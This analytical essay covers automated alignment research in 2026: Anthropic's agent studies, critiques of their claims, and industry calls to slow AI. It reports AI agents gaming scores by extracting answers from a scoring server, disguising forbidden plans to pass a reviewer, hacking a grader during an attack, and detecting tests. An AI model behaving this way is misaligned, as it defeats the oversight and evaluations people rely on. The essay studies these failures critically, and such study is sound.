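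Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), was unsure whether OpenAI's safety cases would be enough, but thought they would put the industry "miles ahead" if the company fully implemented them. That depends partly on whether employees feel able to write an honest dissent. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned in an open letter that staff might become afraid to discuss risks. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), OpenAI replied that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The November account of its reviews mentions only its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as possible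 checks on the decisions.

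## Experiments with automated alignment researchers in 2026

A safety case can be no stronger than the research behind it, and some developers hope that AI systems will do much of that research. Anthropic published two studies of automated alignment researchers, in April and August 2026. If programs to automate alignment research make the lack of a solution visible, the failures in these studies should have been about as easy to see as the successes.

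Both studies continue the work of the Superalignment team. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner helped write the team's 2023 paper on supervising stronger models, and later helped write the April study at Anthropic.

### A weak model supervising a stronger one

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a superintelligence, because none exists. In December 2023, Collin Burns and other members of the Superalignment team proposed a substitute test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A weak AI model stands in for the human supervisor, and a stronger model for the superintelligence.

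The weak model labels a set of training examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The researchers then measure how close the strong model comes to the performance it would have reached with correct labels. Their score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, and S is the strong student's accuracy after learning from the teacher. C is the ceiling, the accuracy the same strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that gets 75% right has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

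A student can surpass its teacher because it may already be able to do the task and only need to learn which task people want it to do. A capable student can learn the general pattern and ignore the teacher's random mistakes, but it may also learn any mistake the teacher keeps repeating.

Researchers need correct answers to calculate the score, and they would not have them for work that no human can judge. A high score therefore shows that a method works on problems with known answers, but people would still have to trust it on work they cannot score.

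### The April study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents try to raise this score. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in its own workspace, with access to a forum for sharing findings, a store of code and a remote server that scored its attempts. The researchers gave each agent a different vague hint, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, but otherwise left the agents to propose ideas, run experiments and decide what to try next. The teacher and student were small, freely available Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

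Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. In five more days, or 800 agent-hours, the agents reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, a score of 0.23 would mean the student improved from 60% to about 67%, and 0.97 would mean it improved to about 89%. But the agents started with working code for the human methods and could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. The researchers conceded that the unlimited scoring had made their test questions more like practice questions, so 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance a little.

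The hints mattered a good deal. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's shorter account of the study, reports that agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, a large improvement but well short of 0.97.

Results were weaker on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers but only 0.47 on checking computer code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and lowered performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

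Anthropic called the method it tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task, not 0.97. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems never to have been tested at production scale. The researchers suspected that they had not drawn out Sonnet's own judgement well enough, since they had only asked it to choose between A and B without reasoning first. They also acknowledged that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to find them.

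The agents sometimes tried to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best by luck, and built on it.

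In the cleverest trick, the agents extracted answers from the scoring server. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one answer and resubmitted them. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. The agents used this method on the five questions they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the test environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of research. Anthropic wrote that it had detected and disqualified the entries, which is reassuring, though it may have missed other tricks.

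These results support the claim about visibility. Nobody could have learned from OpenAI's 2023 plan that agents would steal answers in this way, or that a method could do well on small models and add nothing to a large one. Anthropic also concluded from the study that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

### How people described the April results

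The press was, if anything, more sceptical than the researchers. Wen and colleagues opened by writing that their agents "outperform human researchers" and that automating this kind of research was already practical. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gave the production trial equal prominence, and its headline added that the results had "vanished in production". That was a bit harsh, because the researchers had tried only one method and doubted their own implementation of it. But people who read only the headline would at least have known there was a problem.

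Anthropic described the result more cautiously than its researchers did in their opening summary. It wrote that the result was "certainly not a sign" that frontier models had become general-purpose alignment scientists, because it had deliberately chosen a problem with a single, objective measure of success. It added that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) asked in his newsletter, *Import AI 454*, when machines would be able to propose their own research directions effectively. He thought this would remove "the only meaningful role a human played in this research", and imagined that it might lead to "an entire machine civilization". Clark underrated the human role, because people had also chosen the problem, built the test and caught the agents cheating on it.

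### Ten alignment failures in August

Anthropic's much broader August study bears on Clark's question. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten common faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five more agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code against the rules, which forbade using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. Each agent then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on.

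The score resembles PGR, with a perfect benchmark result as the ceiling. If a model starts at 40% and reaches 70%, it has closed (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or half of the gap. Each fault had three to five scores to improve, and the researchers combined them with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would score about 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. If a method left even one score unimproved, its combined score would be zero.

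| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
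| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
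| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The researchers also withheld one benchmark for each fault from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. Some of the withheld benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, for instance, the withheld benchmark used different games from the same collection.

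Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another, gives better evidence. The researchers did not use it to choose the methods, and its tests still showed improvement on almost every fault. This is considerably better than in April, when the agents' methods often depended on quirks of a single dataset. One reason is that the agents now had to do well on several benchmarks. When the researchers let them train against only one, the results did not generalise.

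### What the fixes cost

Safety training can make a model less useful, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability. Anthropic announced the study in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, writing that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". But in an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that the ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points in five of them. The method that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking also lowered the model's score in school mathematics by 10 points.

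These methods passed because the test of general ability was small. With about 200 questions per subject, a fall had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. Any one of the drops might well be noise. But if the fixes had no effect on instruction-following, the chance of ten falls out of ten would be about 1 in 1,024, or somewhat higher because several runs used the same model. The fixes therefore probably did some harm. The researchers wrote that their check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged", a much weaker claim than Anthropic's.

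### The contest with human researchers

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

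The contest favoured the agents. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and the researchers counted only the best. Chen and colleagues noted that picking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the agents' figure upwards, and they declined to treat the result as a direct comparison. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The humans might have done much better if they could have seen their scores and adjusted their methods.

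The announcement makes the difference between the automated and human researchers look even larger. Anthropic reported that on deception the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, which is the average of their best results over several runs, and that the human researchers closed 20%, which is the average of all their proposals. Anthropic also wrote there that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. That implies that the best human proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on whether "20%" means percentage points or a proportion and on which run is used for the comparison. This is fairly close to the automated researchers' result, even though the person who made the proposal had one attempt and the automated system had 150.

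The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Surprisingly, both groups did about equally well, so the researchers suggested that current agents might not need guidance from experienced people. In April, different starting hints had helped a lot. But the August agents could do without a human supervisor's idea partly because they began by reading a survey of human research, which they mostly followed. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. When the researchers removed the survey in a single trial, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

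### A weaker Claude corrects a stronger one

Leike's original plan needs one generation of AI to help align the next. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not propose new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

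Sonnet's solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic called it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. That comparison overstates the gain, because the production procedure has to prevent many faults besides these ten. Sonnet also trained against Petri, the tool that the researchers had kept as an independent test in their main experiments, so the 65% should be confirmed with another measure. Chen and colleagues cautioned that the finding "does not directly apply to overall alignment". Even so, this fairly successful attempt is the closest any of these studies has come to the bootstrapping that Leike described in 2023.

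Cheating was rarer than the April study might have suggested. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark, disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer, or did both. Only one flagged attempt ranked among the top three attempts for its fault, and none became a reported result.

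The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, the model the agents ran on, and it relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic was "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. It warned that future models might not.

### From "reliably" to "well-characterized"

The researchers later toned down their paper. In the summary, they first described the agents as "preserving general capability", then changed this to "largely preserving" it. They also changed the human researchers' "methods" to "one-shot methods". They removed "Reliably" from the title and limited its claim to "Well-characterized Alignment Failures", meaning faults that people already know how to measure.

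The main results did not change, and the researchers do not appear to have explained the title's new wording. The new wording fits the details better, given what happened to instruction-following and how the human contest worked. The last sentence of the original summary already included "well-characterized", so the new title puts an existing qualification where more people will see it.

### How honest research could mislead

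In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which appeared in May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute assume that the AI researchers are not secretly working against anyone. They argue that the program could still end in disaster, as follows:

1. The purpose of the research is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is not pursuing a hidden goal.
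2. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean giving the system the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply.
3. They must also combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.
4. Human judgement on both tasks is systematically unreliable, so AI systems that learn from it will make mistakes that human reviewers also miss.
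5. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes. Here the later experiment may be the release of a misaligned AI.
6. A developer could therefore collect a large body of convincing research and release a dangerous system in good faith.

Step 3 is easy to underestimate. Suppose there is an even chance that a system is scheming, and that each of ten tests would flag a scheming system half the time and never flag one that isn't scheming. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on one false assumption, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. The same ten passes then leave about a 9% chance that the system is scheming, roughly ninety times higher.

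Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect them to be worse in AI research. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Copies of one model share blind spots. AI models also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

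Chen and colleagues answered this argument. They accepted that automated research can be dangerous where flawed human judgement decides what counts as success, but wrote that in their study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". That is a fair defence of the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues had themselves described this kind of work as an early stage of automation, in which people still set the targets and make the important judgements.

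The reply applies to little beyond the experiment, though. Fallible humans chose the benchmarks and decided how large a loss of ability to tolerate, and AI models graded some of the answers. Someone must also decide what a model's improvement on ten benchmarks means, which is the judgement in step 2. When Anthropic made that judgement in its announcement, it claimed more than the evidence supported.

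Even checking one run is difficult. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes three of its own automated research runs. The first looked reasonably successful, but the team found in the logs that one agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. The human researcher in charge had missed this, despite knowing the task well. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it is the kind of error that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

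A more hopeful proposal, from Carlsmith, is to use automated researchers to do a huge amount of work on evaluation methods, including ways to detect scheming and to study how training generalises. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a method that worked across many subjects might train AI systems to judge work that people judge badly. Working on evaluation first is sensible, but the developer would still have to know that the method had carried over to the tasks without answers, which PGR cannot show.

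Wei Dai's argument about obscure problems also applies to the August study, which removed faults that developers can see and measure. Those faults are the most likely to delay a release. The researchers noted that some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so an automated researcher has no score to improve. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and an experiment on those takes far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore feared that alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their concern is probably the best support in either study for the idea that automating alignment research can make the problem look more urgent, because their own experiment had just succeeded.

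### Taste in safety research

The two studies measured how well agents improve a score. Researchers also need taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying. In April Anthropic suggested that a large number of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste. That is plausible when a reliable score separates good ideas from bad ones, but otherwise someone with taste has to judge them.

Two reports from November 2026 suggest that AI systems may not be good at safety research. On 12 November Zvi Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, "underperforms" on safety research tasks. This could mean that Astra does worse than rival models, or worse than its ability elsewhere would predict. The second would be more worrying, because Astra could then speed up capability research, and perhaps recursive self-improvement, more than it speeds up safety research.

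A week later Mowshowitz described results from TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark that tests models' taste in AI safety research. When a shortcut that models could use to find the answers is removed, scores have been falling over time, most steeply for OpenAI's models, and some are now below chance. Both reports are second-hand, so they are much weaker evidence than the April and August studies.

A score below chance is odd, because random guessing would do better. It could mean that the models still follow the shortcut after it stops working. Mowshowitz offered another explanation, that the models have a different philosophy of research and the "right" answers are matters of opinion. This is quite possible, given the disagreement among alignment experts that Leike described in 2023. In that case, TASTE partly measures agreement with the people who wrote it, and a developer that trained its models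 to score well would pass those people's opinions on to the next automated researcher.

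## The 2026 calls to slow automated AI development

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of companies working towards automated research asked for a way to slow it, and in September the head of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow down. These calls seem to conflict with the moral hazard objection, which holds that a company that plans to automate alignment research will be less willing to slow down. If their plans for alignment led them to make these calls, such plans can produce restraint as well as grants and target dates. But either of two other developments could explain the calls: AI was speeding up capability research, and AI agents had just broken into outside systems.

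### The employees' letter

The employees published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They wrote that the leading AI companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down yet.

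A launch-day copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324. By one count from the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Many of the most senior employees signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter.

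Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the former leaders of Superalignment, also signed. They now wanted the option of slowing AI down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that plans to automate alignment research make the people who propose them complacent. But their reasons can't be inferred from their signatures alone, and signing was not a commitment to anything.

The signatories said little in the letter about how they would use the time. Their three stated purposes were to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Automated alignment research could fall under the first, but so could almost any other work. Nate Soares complained that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean the latest security failures, while the signatories meant machines that outcompete humanity. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because fewer people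 would have signed a letter in plainer language.

Mowshowitz quotes eight of the signatories who explained in public comments why they signed. Several wrote about the speed of progress. Geoff Penington of OpenAI "used to wish it was easier to find big training wins" and now half wished it were harder. Another OpenAI employee wrote that recent events showed alignment needed more resources. A Google DeepMind researcher who posts as Xerxes observed that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. This comment supports the claim that alignment research lets people see that a solution is missing. None of the eight proposed having AI systems do alignment research during a slowdown.

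A commenter named Nick, whom Mowshowitz does not list among the signatories, states that idea most clearly in Mowshowitz's collection. Nick used to think slowing down was pointless, "like slightly delaying a roller coaster". He changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment and interpretability researchers he knew, and came to think six more months might decide the outcome.

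Analysts outside the companies also read the letter as about capability research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan say it implies that companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow progress towards it is a good response. A person could accept all three claims and still think that automated alignment research will never work.

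### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". His second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

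Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei did not ask anyone to halt training.

Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first reason, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it.

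Amodei was unusually clear about how the extra time should be used. He thought that the 2023 proposals to pause had "made little sense", because researchers could have learned little from the models of the day. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now learn a great deal from them, and he believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he had in mind as operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and the testing and evaluation of models. Human researchers could do all of this, so his case for slowing down would be just as strong if Anthropic's second study of automated alignment researchers, published only weeks earlier, had failed.

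### Plans, progress or incidents

OpenAI had been planning to automate alignment research since 2022, and for four years neither it nor its rivals called for a slowdown because of this. The plan therefore does not easily explain the change of mind in the summer of 2026.

Progress in automated capability research is a better explanation for the calls. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it wrote that its own research on recursive self-improvement, published in June before the attack on Hugging Face, pointed to the need for tools to pace development. Amodei had already noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

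The incidents probably spread this concern, but they cannot have started it. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode from September, credits the attack on Hugging Face with reaching the public where years of talk about extinction had not. The attack came before the letter, so it could have been a cause, although one guest remembered the opposite order. Before the attack, Mowshowitz would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the tools were poor and it was too early. Afterwards he thought that OpenAI in particular might have to stop and repair severe alignment problems.

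In a November update to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reported that documented work on safety and alignment had risen by 77% between January and September, as new researchers joined and existing ones changed subject. The growth picked up significantly after the company's response to the attack. Some of it came before that response and must have had other causes. The plan to automate alignment may have been one, but OpenAI does not attribute the increase to any such plan.

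The plans and the progress are partly connected causes, however. Mowshowitz objected in 2023 that an AI system that can do alignment research can also do capability research. A developer that builds automated researchers for alignment is therefore helping to build what frightened the letter's signatories. A plan can thus make AI safety more urgent by adding to the danger.

One argument for restraint did start from a safety plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and by keeping misaligned systems too weak, relative to aligned ones, to endanger the world. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, from December 2026, notes that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Barak's plan concerns monitoring more than research, but it shows how someone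 working out what AI-assisted safety requires may find that it needs more time than competition allows.

### When a pause is worth most

A plan to automate alignment research can also change when people think a pause is worthwhile. Such a plan relies on the second of Carlsmith's feedback loops, in which capable AI accelerates safety research. Suppose automated researchers work s times as fast as people did before them, and people can trust a share q of the results. A pause of T months then yields the equivalent of T × s × q months of research at the old rate.

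With s = 10 and q = 1, a one-month pause allows ten months' worth of research. The same pause before the automated researchers existed would have allowed only one. Someone who believes in the plan can therefore oppose a pause in 2023 and support one a few years later without changing their mind about the danger. Nick's comment follows this reasoning. Amodei also prefers a late pause, but because he thinks recent models are better to study, no matter who studies them.

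If people can trust only a tenth of the results, then q = 0.1, the month yields one month of research, and waiting no longer has an advantage. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that people know which tenth to trust. Bowkis and his colleagues argued that people often will not know, in which case the other nine tenths could make a dangerous system look safe.

Work that only people can do also reduces the speedup. If AI does nine months of a ten-month project ten times as fast, but people still need the remaining month to check the work, the project takes 1.9 months, which is about five times as fast rather than ten.

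A worse problem is that the argument sets no limit on waiting. If automated researchers double in speed every year, a month's pause will always produce twice as much research if it is delayed by a year. Let h be the chance that people lose control of AI, or lose the ability to pause, during that year. Someone who counted only the research would wait whenever 2 × (1 − h) is greater than 1, that is, whenever h is below one half. Few people would accept a 49% chance of disaster to get more productive alignment research later. A sensible rule has to include the harm from the disaster itself, and under such a rule the best time to pause could easily come well before automated researchers are most useful.

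According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier now, until their security and alignment are good enough to continue. If nobody slows down, he thinks there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He doubts that a late pause would work. Because companies' security is weak, he fears it will be "very costly and painful for us to slow down" once they have very powerful systems. If a company holds a system back to make it safe, someone may steal the system or the methods for building it, and the delay will achieve much less than planned.

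### Conitzer's "Hail Mary"

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, agrees that highly capable AI should help with alignment research but considers fully automating that research close to a contradiction in terms. If people hand over all the remaining work, building the system that takes it over is the last alignment research they will ever do, and they will either have aligned that system or not. He doubts that they can do this well without a clear idea of what recursive self-improvement would lead to. He considers an automated alignment researcher better than nothing if developers are going to start the process anyway, but calls relying on it for safety a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

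Yet Conitzer's impression is that people who are passionate about automated alignment research "do not at all feel ready" for recursive self-improvement today. This counts against the charge of complacency, though he gives no survey or names to support it. He had spent part of October at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where most attendees were already alarmed. His working group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member could not imagine a reasonable list and declined to take part. The others filled a spreadsheet with suggestions that ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

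Conitzer also offers a simple model of why developers might go ahead regardless. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, and each program that starts does expected damage r to both players. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0. He also considers a version in which two programs are no more dangerous than one, because recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does.

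| Damage r | Do two programs double the damage? | Best choice for each player | Result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | Start | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | Yes | Start | −1/2 |
| 3/2 | Yes | Do not start | 0 |
| 3/2 | No | Copy the other player | 0 if neither starts, −1/2 if both do |

At r = 3/4 the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither had started. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same comparison for the companies' position in July, when no developer thought it could risk slowing down alone. Some people at the FAR.AI event, including Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, rejected the comparison. If the danger is as great as many signatories fear, the players are in the third or fourth row, where neither loses anything by holding back,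 though in the fourth row this is true only if the other also holds back.

Conitzer's model does not include automated alignment, but it is easy to add. Suppose two developers both believe that r is 3/2 and that the damage adds up, so neither starts. Then a plan to automate alignment leads them to believe that r is only 3/4, so both start. If the plan fails and r is still 3/2, each ends up with −2. If the plan works as promised and halves r, each still ends up with −1/2, which is worse than the 0 they would have had without it. The plan leaves them better off only if it brings r below 1/2 or if they have some way to hold each other back. This is the strongest form of the moral hazard objection, and it also explains why someone who believes in automated alignment might sincerely ask governments for a way to slow down.

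### What the companies did

Anthropic's record before and after the letter is the main evidence on the other side. In February 2026, five months before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes careful developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

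That last promise is weaker than the old pledge because it depends on what the company believes rather than on which safeguards it has. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it could not. The moral hazard objection predicts this kind of confidence, but Amodei attributes his to careful training, the ability to look inside models and a willingness to hold them back, not to automated researchers.

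Development also continued and sped up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, a period in which Amodei published his first essay. It found that since October 2025 the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of the figure. By that estimate, if Anthropic's overall rate has doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

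The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the speed-up were unreleased. Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, so at least one run ended around or after Amodei's call to slow down. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive with it. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

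METR's doubling concerns capabilities, but if alignment research has sped up equally, a month's pause at Anthropic in October would have allowed about as much alignment research as two months at the old rate. That is still far short of a tenfold gain. If people could trust less than half of the results, the late pause would have no advantage over an earlier one.

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap". That argument is reasonable for someone who fears acceleration, but it also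 serves a company's interest in protecting its trade secrets. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment.

Financial pressure makes it even harder for AI companies to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public share offering. Investors will want the company to grow, while its chief executive wants the industry to slow down. Cynics suspect that the warnings are advertising, though Conitzer wonders whether any company would market a product by describing how much damage it can do.

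Amodei had asked for limits that companies and governments would adopt together, so Anthropic did not break a promise by continuing. But neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed to a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House did move towards other parts of Amodei's plan. He noted in November that its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators, and that the White House had begun setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Governments can also delay a model when they want to. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in the summer Anthropic had suspended two models for several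 weeks to comply with US export controls.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She also describes how OpenAI released the model Astra even though testers had told the company that they could not determine whether it was safe. Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested.

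In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow the same principles voluntarily and that outside evaluators had started work. Bringing in these evaluators was the only step that both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to take without waiting for others. Mowshowitz reported that by early December neither company was giving them the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because both had intellectual property to protect.
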